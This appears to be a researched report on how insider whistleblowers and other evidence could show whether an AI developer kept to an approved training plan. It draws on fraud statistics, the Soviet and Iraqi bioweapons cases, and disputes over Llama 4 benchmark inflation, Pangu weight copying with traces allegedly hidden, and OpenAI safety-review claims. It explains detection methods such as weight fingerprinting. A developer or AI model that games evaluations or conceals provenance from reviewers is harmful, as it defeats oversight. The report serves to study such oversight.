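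One of their four measures was restatements, in which a company corrects its past accounts for something worse than a clerical error. The published totals imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) restated their accounts, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9 percent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34. The other measures gave between 0.29 and 0.52. The researchers' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. On that estimate, one in three large frauds is detected, and about 10 percent of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

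The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud than other companies on any of eight measures, and from 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The second is almost certainly false, since no search finds everything, so Dyck and colleagues treat one-third as an upper limit. Some error in the other direction is possible, because a nervous new auditor might demand a restatement over a judgment call that another auditor would have accepted.

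Combining the two studies, employees publicly expose roughly 4 to 6 percent of all large frauds, if they are the first to expose one in eight detected cases and if a third to a half of cases are detected. This estimate leaves out employees who complained internally or wrote to a regulator that did nothing. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can take place without several employees knowing, which would mean that in most cases employees knew about the fraud but didn't expose it publicly.

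### Retaliation, protection and rewards

In 37 percent of the 27 cases, the employee who reported the wrongdoing concealed their identity (the paper's introduction gives 45 percent). Of those whose names became public, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for a whistleblower at Xerox said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again". These employees had all decided that reporting was worth the risk, so colleagues who stayed silent may have expected worse.

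Money seems to affect whether employees report fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies bill the government for much of their work, so an employee there can often bring a qui tam suit, a private suit over a false claim for public money, and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Three such suits in the sample paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after five to ten years. The gap between industries remained when the researchers allowed for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. But 41 percent is only about nine of the 22 health care cases, and three fewer would have lowered the share to 27 percent.

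The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud but did not reward them. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it led more employees to come forward. Their data end two years after the act passed, so this is weak evidence that protection fails, but it suggests that a new statute like SB 53 may not produce many reports in its early years.

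In 2010 Congress extended rewards to securities fraud in general. People who volunteer original information receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties if it leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, an average of about $2.4 million each. Yearly totals vary widely, partly because a few awards are very large. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* puts the totals at $600 million in fiscal 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*.

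It is harder to tell whether rewards or protection prevent fraud. Dyck and colleagues studied only frauds that somebody exposed, and they note that such a sample can't show how many frauds a mechanism prevented. Comparing the number of exposed frauds before and after a reward programme begins wouldn't settle the question either, because rewards could lead people to expose more frauds even while the total number fell.

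### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined how people get from noticing a problem to reporting it, with AI regulation in mind. Fraud statistics reveal little about this process. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Many of the results are ranges, with every unknown case counted as a no in the lower figure and as a yes in the upper.

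At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Half went first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, most often harassment, and 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly. Only 13 percent reported anonymously. In at least 40 percent of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that a report would lead to action. The frontier AI staff in the survey that Ganz and Koch cite had similar doubts about whether the government would act.

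In a sample of employees who reported real wrongdoing, at least 87 percent appeared to have a moral motive and at least a third also had a grudge. A report from an employee with a grudge can therefore be true, but the sample can't show whether reviewers should give such reports less weight, because it contains no false reports for comparison.

The lack of false reports is part of a larger selection problem that Beri and Baker acknowledge. They sampled only people whose reports succeeded, and only cases famous enough to be on a list, so the 30 cases can't show what share of witnesses speak up or what share of reports are correct. The figure for anonymity is surely too low, since journalists prefer a story with a name in it, and Dyck and colleagues found concealed identities about three times as often. The figure for retaliation could be too high or too low, because retaliation makes a case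 more newsworthy, but the threat of it also keeps people quiet and therefore out of the sample.

### Months instead of years

In four-fifths of the 30 cases, the wrongdoing was still going on when the whistleblower found it. Where its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years, and in a quarter of those cases it lasted eight years or more. The selection problem affects this figure too, because longer misconduct gives more people a chance to notice it and lose patience. By comparison, the example training run would reach its compute cap in about 145 days, and a skipped pause might be over in an afternoon.

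At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A delay of that length is long for a training run, though short for a fraud. An engineer who spent eight months deciding whether to report a skipped pause would come forward after the run had ended, and quite possibly after the model's release. If the engineer told a manager first, as half of the 30 did, the reviewer would hear even later. A reviewer who has to decide on the day the run ends should therefore expect many true reports to arrive after the decision, and would do well to keep the power to reopen it.

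Fraud also tends to be easier for outsiders to detect than a training breach. A company with false accounts has to falsify them again every quarter, and outsiders can read the results. Short sellers, analysts and journalists exposed about two-fifths of the 152 frauds, working largely from public information. They would have almost no such information about what inputs a reward function had used. Employees would probably make up a larger share of those who expose training breaches than of those who expose fraud, but the share of breaches that anyone exposes could easily be lower than a third.

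A breach can remain reportable after the training run ends, provided the company keeps the logs. If the developer has told the reviewer or the public that it kept to the plan, that false statement stands until someone corrects it, and employees who join later may come across the old logs.

Rewards like the SEC's would require much larger penalties than those in California's SB 53. The act offers no reward, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not on its own exceed the SEC's threshold for paying one. Thirty percent of that fine would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does, unless the sanctions are large enough to make up for lost careers. An employee might already be able to get an SEC reward if a developer misled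 its investors about how it trained a model, because that could be securities fraud.

### Whether rewards invite false reports

Paying for information gives people a reason to exaggerate or invent it. The usual reply is that the SEC pays only after a successful enforcement action, so a false report earns nothing. This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate fraud, but it doesn't stop people from sending in reports that take no effort to write. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026), the SEC received an estimated 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, the most since the programme began, and two people had sent 12,000 tips between them. The SEC made 48 awards that year, about one for every 560 tips. That ratio doesn't measure accuracy, since awards come years after the tips and many true tips lead to small sanctions or none. But somebody has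 to read every tip, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people do this work.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less for compliance than how often they succeed. Let S be the penalty, p the chance that a developer pays it after breaking the plan, and q the chance that it pays after keeping to the plan. Breaking the plan then adds (p − q)S to the developer's expected penalties, and a developer that cares only about money will comply if this is more than it would gain from the breach. If the penalty is $100 million, p is 30 percent and q is 1 percent, the deterrent is $29 million. If rewards raise p to 50 percent and leave q unchanged, it rises to $49 million. If they also raise q to 25 percent, it is only $25 million, which is less than it was without the rewards.

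Some evidence suggests that q stays low. Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous suits in health care, where rewards are common, than in other industries. This test is only indirect, because shareholders' lawyers, not whistleblowers, brought those suits. Another objection is that payment might discourage people who would have reported on principle. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's review of experiments, which found that rewards increase reporting but found conflicting evidence on whether they discourage principled reporters. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's own study used a process that could have paid them, so the strong moral motives in that sample don't show what happens when money is on offer.

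Paying rewards only for confirmed reports works only if someone can confirm them. SEC investigators can subpoena bank records and emails, but the means of checking a training run are weaker. An office that couldn't tell true reports from false ones would either pay for some false reports or reject true ones and discourage other engineers from reporting. Still, confirming a specific report is much easier than searching a whole run. A random check of reward inputs can easily miss a rare error, but if an engineer names the environment and the date, investigators need to open only one log. A reward programme for AI could reasonably ask for that much detail before it opens an investigation.

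## Insiders and the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes

Confirming an insider's report is much harder when nobody has the right to inspect. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, has no inspection system, so its members have had to rely on official declarations, intelligence and occasional reports from insiders.

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention provided for on-site verification. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed this provision when they negotiated the final text, which they signed in April 1972. The treaty took effect in March 1975. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From 1987 members exchanged yearly declarations about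 their laboratories, but nobody checked them. Dando and Whitby (2025) think that an effective convention would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that rapid change is unlikely.

### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk deaths

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention, its leaders approved a massive expansion that would use the new techniques of genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for drug and biotechnology research. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that real civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites.

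Davis puts Biopreparat's staff at 50,000 or more at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 people at the Defence Ministry's own sites. The Spectator (1993) gave 25,000 for Biopreparat. Nobody has published a count of those who knew what the work was for. Some of the sites were workshops and garages, but many of the scientists and technicians held a special clearance that marked them as part of a weapons programme.

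In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Declassified American files published by the National Security Archive show that Soviet officials refused to let investigators visit the city, and that US analysts could not tell whether the death toll was below 100 or close to 1,000. Even after the outbreak, Davis writes, a senior British official described the threat from biological weapons as "nebulous".

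Some independent experts also found the official story plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson in the 1980s, when Soviet doctors presented autopsy material in support of it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to Sverdlovsk to test it. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air. That evidence had existed since 1979, but outsiders needed access to the city to collect it.

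### Pasechnik, Alibek and the Russian admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), one of the main histories, dates his defection to March. He was the programme's first defector, more than 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention and more than 14 years after it took effect. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he had learned his laboratory's real purpose only once it was running. British officials were cautious about his account at first because they knew little about him.

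The United States and Britain protested privately in March 1990. Over the next 16 months, their leaders and diplomats raised the matter with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) made public other internal documents, in which Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up.

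Pasechnik's information led to the first British and American visit to Biopreparat sites, in January 1991. At one of them, a researcher let slip that the laboratory was working with smallpox, and senior staff then denied it. In return, Soviet experts visited former American weapons sites that December. The group included Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who later took the name Ken Alibek. His book *Biohazard* describes how the visit convinced him that the United States had really given up its programme.

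Boris Yeltsin became leader of an independent Russia around the start of 1992. Under American pressure he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and in April he issued a decree to end it. Later that year Alibek, like Pasechnik a senior insider, fled to the United States and gave officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat. His account confirmed what Pasechnik had told the British after arriving three years earlier.

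The admission didn't settle whether the work had stopped. In September 1992 Russia agreed to allow visits to its military sites as well. A minister told the UK Parliament that British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. But Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on access to the military sites until the talks failed, and that the three main sites have stayed closed. Zilinskas says that under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

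Some details remain in dispute. Davis writes that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles ready to carry plague before 1985, but Leitenberg says nobody has found evidence of such a warhead. Similarly, a reviewer should expect that an insider's central claim about AI training may be right even if the insider is wrong about things further from their own work.

### Iraq's growth medium and Hussein Kamel

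Iraq faced far stricter controls. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a team of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq had to submit what the Council called "full, final and complete" disclosures. In those of May 1992 and March 1995, it admitted only to a small defensive research project with ten staff.

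The inspectors first made real progress in autumn 1994, when they used purchasing records to try to account for all the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria) that Iraq had bought. In a conclusion quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, they said this review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam, supposedly an animal-feed plant, was a weapons factory.

UNSCOM (1995) reported in April 1995 that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospitals that used less than 200 kilograms a year. That was enough for about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. It had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally buy packages of up to a kilogram. The inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed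 it along with the paperwork. Iraq produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

These records made Iraq's story untenable, but couldn't show whether it had put any bacteria into weapons. In June, UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) went no further than a "high risk" that Iraq had used the purchases to make biological agents. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from that October, gives most of the dates for what happened next:

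| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Iraq admits to an offensive programme that made two agents in bulk, but denies filling weapons with them |
| 4 August | Iraq repeats the denial in a formal declaration, against the inspectors' advice |
| 7 August | General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, leaves Baghdad for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq withdraws the declaration and admits to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
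| 20 August | Iraq directs inspectors to a farm it says belonged to Kamel, where they find over half a million pages of documents in a chicken house |
| 22 August | UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, interviews Kamel in Jordan |

Iraq admitted to the programme five weeks before Kamel left, under pressure from the evidence about growth medium, although popular accounts often credit him with exposing it. His departure then led Iraq to disclose what the purchasing records could not show. Iraq made its largest admission five days before Ekeus interviewed him, presumably because it expected him to talk. An insider can therefore change an official account before giving any evidence, if the people responsible for it know what the insider could reveal. Developers might likewise correct a false attestation if they learned that a reviewer was about to interview a former engineer.

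The interview itself was less decisive. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records that Kamel confirmed the filled bombs and said there had been "very few" missile warheads. He agreed when Ekeus suggested 25, but this was weak confirmation because the number came from Ekeus. Kamel also said that Iraq had never flight-tested chemical or biological warheads, though he said he might have forgotten a chemical test. By the end of September, Iraq had disclosed three flight tests of chemical warheads.

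Kamel was more useful in assessing other people's evidence. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency showed him a document that appeared to come from inside the Iraqi nuclear programme. He pointed out mistakes in it and called it a fake, as the agency had already concluded. He also said that Iraq had destroyed all its biological weapons after inspections began.

UNSCOM still didn't accept Iraq's new account as complete. The documents from the farm covered only a fraction of the biological programme, and some contradicted what Iraqi officials had said. The inspectors credited their own monitoring with detecting the programme, and in 1999 UNSCOM divided its whole disarmament record into the periods before and after Kamel's departure. Both judgments seem fair. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after a promise of pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

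### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Kamel was right that Iraq no longer had biological weapons, as American investigators concluded in 2004, after the invasion. Until then, few people had been willing to believe it. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and Davis wrote in 1999 that UNSCOM had no confidence that the programme was over. People were therefore inclined to believe an informant who said that Iraq was still cheating.

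One such informant was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who arrived in Germany in 1999 and sought asylum. He told German intelligence he had worked as a chemical engineer at a plant that put biological weapons laboratories on trucks. American agencies knew him by the codename Curveball. He had made the laboratories up, and in 2011 he said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

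German officials would not let American officers question Curveball. The US Defense Intelligence Agency received summaries of his interviews and circulated nearly a hundred reports based on them, but the unit that circulated the reports didn't think it was its job to check the source. Analysts at other agencies assumed that someone had checked him. The only American to meet Curveball before the war was a military doctor, who came away with doubts. The German and British intelligence services also had doubts. The doctor objected to the use of Curveball's claims in US Secretary of State Colin Powell's upcoming speech at the United Nations. A CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

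Powell told the Security Council about the mobile laboratories on 5 February 2003 and said that other sources supported the account. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of those sources a fabricator the previous May, but the warning had not reached the people preparing the speech. UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq a few months earlier, visited Curveball's old workplace three days after the speech and found a wall where he had said trucks drove through. The invasion still began in March, and CIA officers did not question Curveball until a year later.

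His story was fairly easy to check, because he had named a building and inspectors were in the country. But the Germans controlled access to him, the Americans distributed his claims, and few of the people who relied on those claims had a strong reason to look for faults in them.

A government reviewer of an AI model could end up in a similar position if California's Attorney General sent only a summary of an SB 53 report and the reviewer could not question the engineer who made the report. If another agency sent a summary of the same report, the second summary could look like independent confirmation. The reviewer would need to know whether both summaries came from one person, and to look at the training logs before acting on either.

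Governments have also planted false insider reports. Leitenberg describes an American operation that used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the biological weapons programme the United States had ended in 1969 was continuing in secret. Officials stopped the operation in mid-1971, the year Soviet leaders approved the expansion of their own programme. The known Soviet documents never mention the operation, so its influence is unknown. A rival AI company would have an obvious motive to plant false reports too.

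### Why so few people spoke

Thousands of people may have known what Biopreparat's work was for, but none is publicly known to have told the outside world before Pasechnik. Suppose that only one in ten of its 25,000 employees (the lower estimate) knew, and that each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of revealing it. About 36 of them would then have done so between March 1975 and October 1989. That figure is too high mainly because the same conditions silenced all of them, so having more employees did little to make a leak more likely.

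Many insiders knew too little because the work was compartmentalised. Zilinskas describes a special "F clearance" for the biological programme, which was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers didn't learn about high-level decisions. American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993, and the two volumes of results never mention the word "biological".

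Those who did know had passed security screening, and the KGB gave them a reason to carry on. Former scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that officers had said at compulsory briefings that the United States had a secret programme too. Some found this crude, but others may have believed it. Alibek could not see the American sites until December 1991.

Speaking out was also dangerous. Soviet law treated disclosure to a foreign power as treason, which could carry the death penalty. Few citizens could travel abroad, and Pasechnik defected during a business trip to Paris, an opportunity most of his staff would never have had. Even after 1992, Russians could go to prison for revealing details of the old programme.

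Most of this does not apply to an AI company. An engineer in California can resign, hire a lawyer and call a reporter without risking prison for treason. The more likely consequences are losing a career and some equity, and perhaps being sued. Staff also move between rival companies, and take with them at least a general idea of how their former employer worked.

Companies can reproduce compartments more easily than any other part of the Soviet system, and they have a legitimate reason to do so, since they need to protect trade secrets and model weights. The small teams behind the data filter and the reward code in the example run are compartments of this kind. Iraq's biological programme is a closer comparison for these teams than Biopreparat. By Iraq's own account, it had about ten research staff in 1985 and about 18 after a move in 1987, and the full story came out only after someone at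 the very top defected. The KGB's justification also has a counterpart at AI companies. An engineer who believes that every rival is skipping safety tests may see little point in reporting that their own company skipped one.

A classified AI project would be much closer to the Soviet case. Zilinskas compares the F clearance to the American clearance for Sensitive Compartmented Information, which staff on such a project would probably need. They could be prosecuted for telling a journalist or a foreign inspector about a breach. Unlike Soviet scientists, Americans with clearances can lawfully take complaints to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees. But if the reviewer were an international body, as some AI treaty proposals envisage, staff could lawfully report to it only if their government had agreed in advance.

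A developer would also need to keep its secret for far less time than the Soviet Union did. It could easily keep a breach quiet for the five months of the example run with ordinary confidentiality agreements and a few small teams, without any of the KGB's methods. The reviewer would do better to start with purchases, as the inspectors in Iraq did. If a developer had paid for 20 percent more chip-hours than its declared training accounted for, the reviewer could ask the infrastructure team what the extra chip-hours were for, even if no employee had come forward.

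## Insider accounts of training and release at AI companies

No engineer is publicly known to have reported a breach of an approved training plan, partly because few such plans exist. The closest cases are disputes over whether a company told the truth about how it trained a model or cleared it for release.

### Meta's Llama 4 and the benchmark questions

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with high scores on benchmarks, the sets of test questions used to compare models. Within days an anonymous post in Chinese alleged that Meta's leaders had proposed mixing benchmark questions into post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The author claimed to have worked on the model and to have resigned over this. Training on test questions can raise a model's score without improving the abilities the test is meant to measure. Ahmad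 Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, denied that the company had trained on test sets.

Many other researchers who then tried to reproduce Meta's scores got different results, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Al-Dahle attributed this to differences between the cloud services that ran the models, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving to found a startup that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had raised its scores by running different versions of the model on different tests.

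LeCun's remarks support a claim about how Meta presented its results, but not the anonymous claim about training. A team can tune one version of a model for conversation and another for mathematics, then report whichever does better on each test, without training either on any test questions. This would raise the reported scores even if the versions were equally good. If there are ten such versions and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of one point, reporting the best of the ten on every benchmark adds about 1.5 points on average.

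The remarks also revealed less than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that the use of different versions became public almost immediately after the release. LeCun did not lead the Llama team, so he may have known about the testing only second-hand, and he criticised the company harshly in the same interview. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". That loss of confidence would be consistent with either kind of misconduct, or simply with a disappointing model.

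No public evidence has settled the claim about training. Anyone can download the Llama 4 weights and check whether the models complete benchmark questions word for word. But many benchmark questions are on the public web, so a positive result might only mean that nobody filtered them out of the pretraining text. To find out whether someone deliberately added them to post-training, an investigator would need Meta's data lists and the messages of the people who drew them up. The anonymous post alleged a proposal to do this, which the team could have rejected. A reviewer of the example run who heard that virology papers had entered the training data would face the same difficulty. An executive's admission that the company had exaggerated its test scores shouldn't count as confirmation of that claim.

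### How the Pangu comparison worked

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model process each token. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The paper argued that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Upcycling means copying a model's weights into a larger mixture of experts and training it further. Alibaba's licence allowed others to reuse Qwen2.5-14B, so the main question was whether Huawei had told the truth about where its model came from.

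The comparison uses the attention matrices, the grids of weights that control how a model combines information from different tokens. Each layer of the model has four: query, key, value and output. For one type of matrix, the method has three steps:

1. In every layer, calculate the standard deviation of the weights in the matrix, which measures how widely they spread around their average: σₗ = std(Mₗ), where Mₗ is the matrix in layer l.
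2. Put these numbers in order of depth, which gives one curve for each model. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve to the same length.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two curves, which is 1 if they have exactly the same shape and near 0 if their shapes are unrelated.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Across twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

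Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models with a known origin. The curves barely changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled its own Qwen-1.8B into a mixture of experts, the closest parallel to what Huawei had allegedly done. Shuffling the weights within a matrix would not hide a copy from this test, because it leaves their standard deviation unchanged.

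### Objections to the score

Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reported that the lab also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips.

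HonestAGI's second piece of evidence was that Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as Zhang Xinyue (2025) noted on the Chinese business site TMTPost. Huawei said that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That is a reasonable answer on this point, because engineers often borrow open-source code, and a copyright notice in a code file doesn't show where the weights came from.

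The correlation of 0.927 is stronger evidence, but it is less decisive than it looks. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two unrelated curves that both rise with depth can correlate strongly. Yoon and colleagues themselves found correlations as high as 0.9 between different Qwen models.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later used HonestAGI's measure to compare models that different developers had trained independently with models of different sizes from the same series. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably, even around 0.92. Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores, so their 0.92 may not correspond exactly to HonestAGI's. Models that really do share a base also scored high. The method therefore seems good at detecting copies but may also flag some models that aren't copies.

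Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) designed the tool in *modelDNA* to avoid false accusations, which they regard as the worst error it could make. It combines HonestAGI's curves with three other measures and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. In a test of 15 public models against eight possible parents, it made no false accusations in 107 opportunities. That is a good result, though a tool with a true error rate of nearly 3 percent could also produce it.

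HonestAGI's least supported claim was that the model's core contributors were probably aware of misconduct. A model's weights can show that it came from another model, but not whether its contributors knew about it.

### A second test and an anonymous insider

HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun it. But Huawei had published the weights, so others could run their own tests. Zhang (2025) of Tsinghua University did so within about a month in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, using a method whose results are much harder to dismiss.

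Every language model has an embedding table, which gives each token a list of numbers. In these two models the lists have 5,120 positions. Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that both models use and calculated the rotation that best turned one table into the other. For models that developed independently, this rotation should look random. If one model grew out of the other, each position in one table should correspond to a single position in the other. Zhang's score, c, measures how close the rotation comes to such a one-to-one pairing, and its maximum here is 5,120. For unrelated models, the probability p of scoring at least c by chance is roughly

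p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2)

where n is the number of positions and n! is the number of possible pairings. With n = 5,120, the formula implies that unrelated models should almost never score above about 280. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B scored 3,862.

Zhang tested one innocent explanation, that Huawei and Alibaba had trained on much the same text, by training four small models from two sets of starting weights and two datasets. Models matched when they shared starting weights, even if their training data differed, but not when they shared only the data. The method also found no link between independent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Zhang warns that rounding errors could in an unlucky case halve the score, but half of 3,862 is still nearly seven times what chance would explain. The positions also appear to be in a different order in the two models, which further training alone would not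 cause, and Zhang classes the case as obfuscation.

The insider's account, a long anonymous text in Chinese, appeared on GitHub two days after HonestAGI's paper. Its author claimed to belong to the Pangu team and alleged that a group within the lab had made Pangu Pro MoE by continuing to train Qwen2.5-14B, while telling colleagues that the model was built from a small Huawei model. The author said many engineers in another Huawei laboratory knew about this because they had to adapt the model to the company's systems. The author also reported hearing from colleagues that the group had tried to remove the traces of Qwen.

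Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the text. An outsider could have taken its central claim from the paper, which appeared first, so the text adds little to the evidence that Huawei reused the weights. It is more useful on matters that the weights can't show, such as who knew and whether anyone meant to deceive. An investigator who could interview the engineers who adapted the model could easily check those details, but the public can't, and the part about hiding the traces is hearsay.

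No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dispute. Zhang's result makes it very likely that Pangu Pro MoE inherited weights from Qwen2.5-14B, which would make the lab's denial false. It is less clear whether the people who wrote the denial knew it was false, because the lab may have relied on the same group that the anonymous author accused.

None of the five terms in the example plan covers where a model's weights come from, but their origin affects the compute cap. A developer that started from someone else's model and declared only its own training would leave out the computation used to train the original. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, which Alibaba trained on about 18 trillion tokens, that would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. The reviewer could ask for the first checkpoint of the run and compare it with known models, since further training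 would make a match harder to detect.

### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

The closest public example of a broken plan concerns a model's release, not its training. A group at OpenAI, the Deployment Safety Board, evaluated risky releases. Several people have accused Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, of making false statements about what the group had approved or needed to review. News reports sometimes combine three separate episodes into one.

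In the earliest alleged incident, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a biography of Altman, reported this in 2025 based on interviews, not sworn testimony.

Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved it. That deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

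Sworn testimony about the third episode comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Jurors watched a recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety* that a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No". The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, because Tasha McCauley, another former director, also accused Altman of dishonesty about that model's launch and the lawyers' advice.

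Murati testified that she contacted Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure that the model went through the safety board anyway, according to tokenfeed's *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety*. If so, she described a false statement about a required review that then took place, though her testimony is sometimes taken to mean that OpenAI skipped it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness on nonprofit boards about a stronger version, in which Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. The expert said that a board could not accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra makes clear that he was answering on the assumption that Molo would prove those facts. Murati's account seems to contradict the claim that there was no review.

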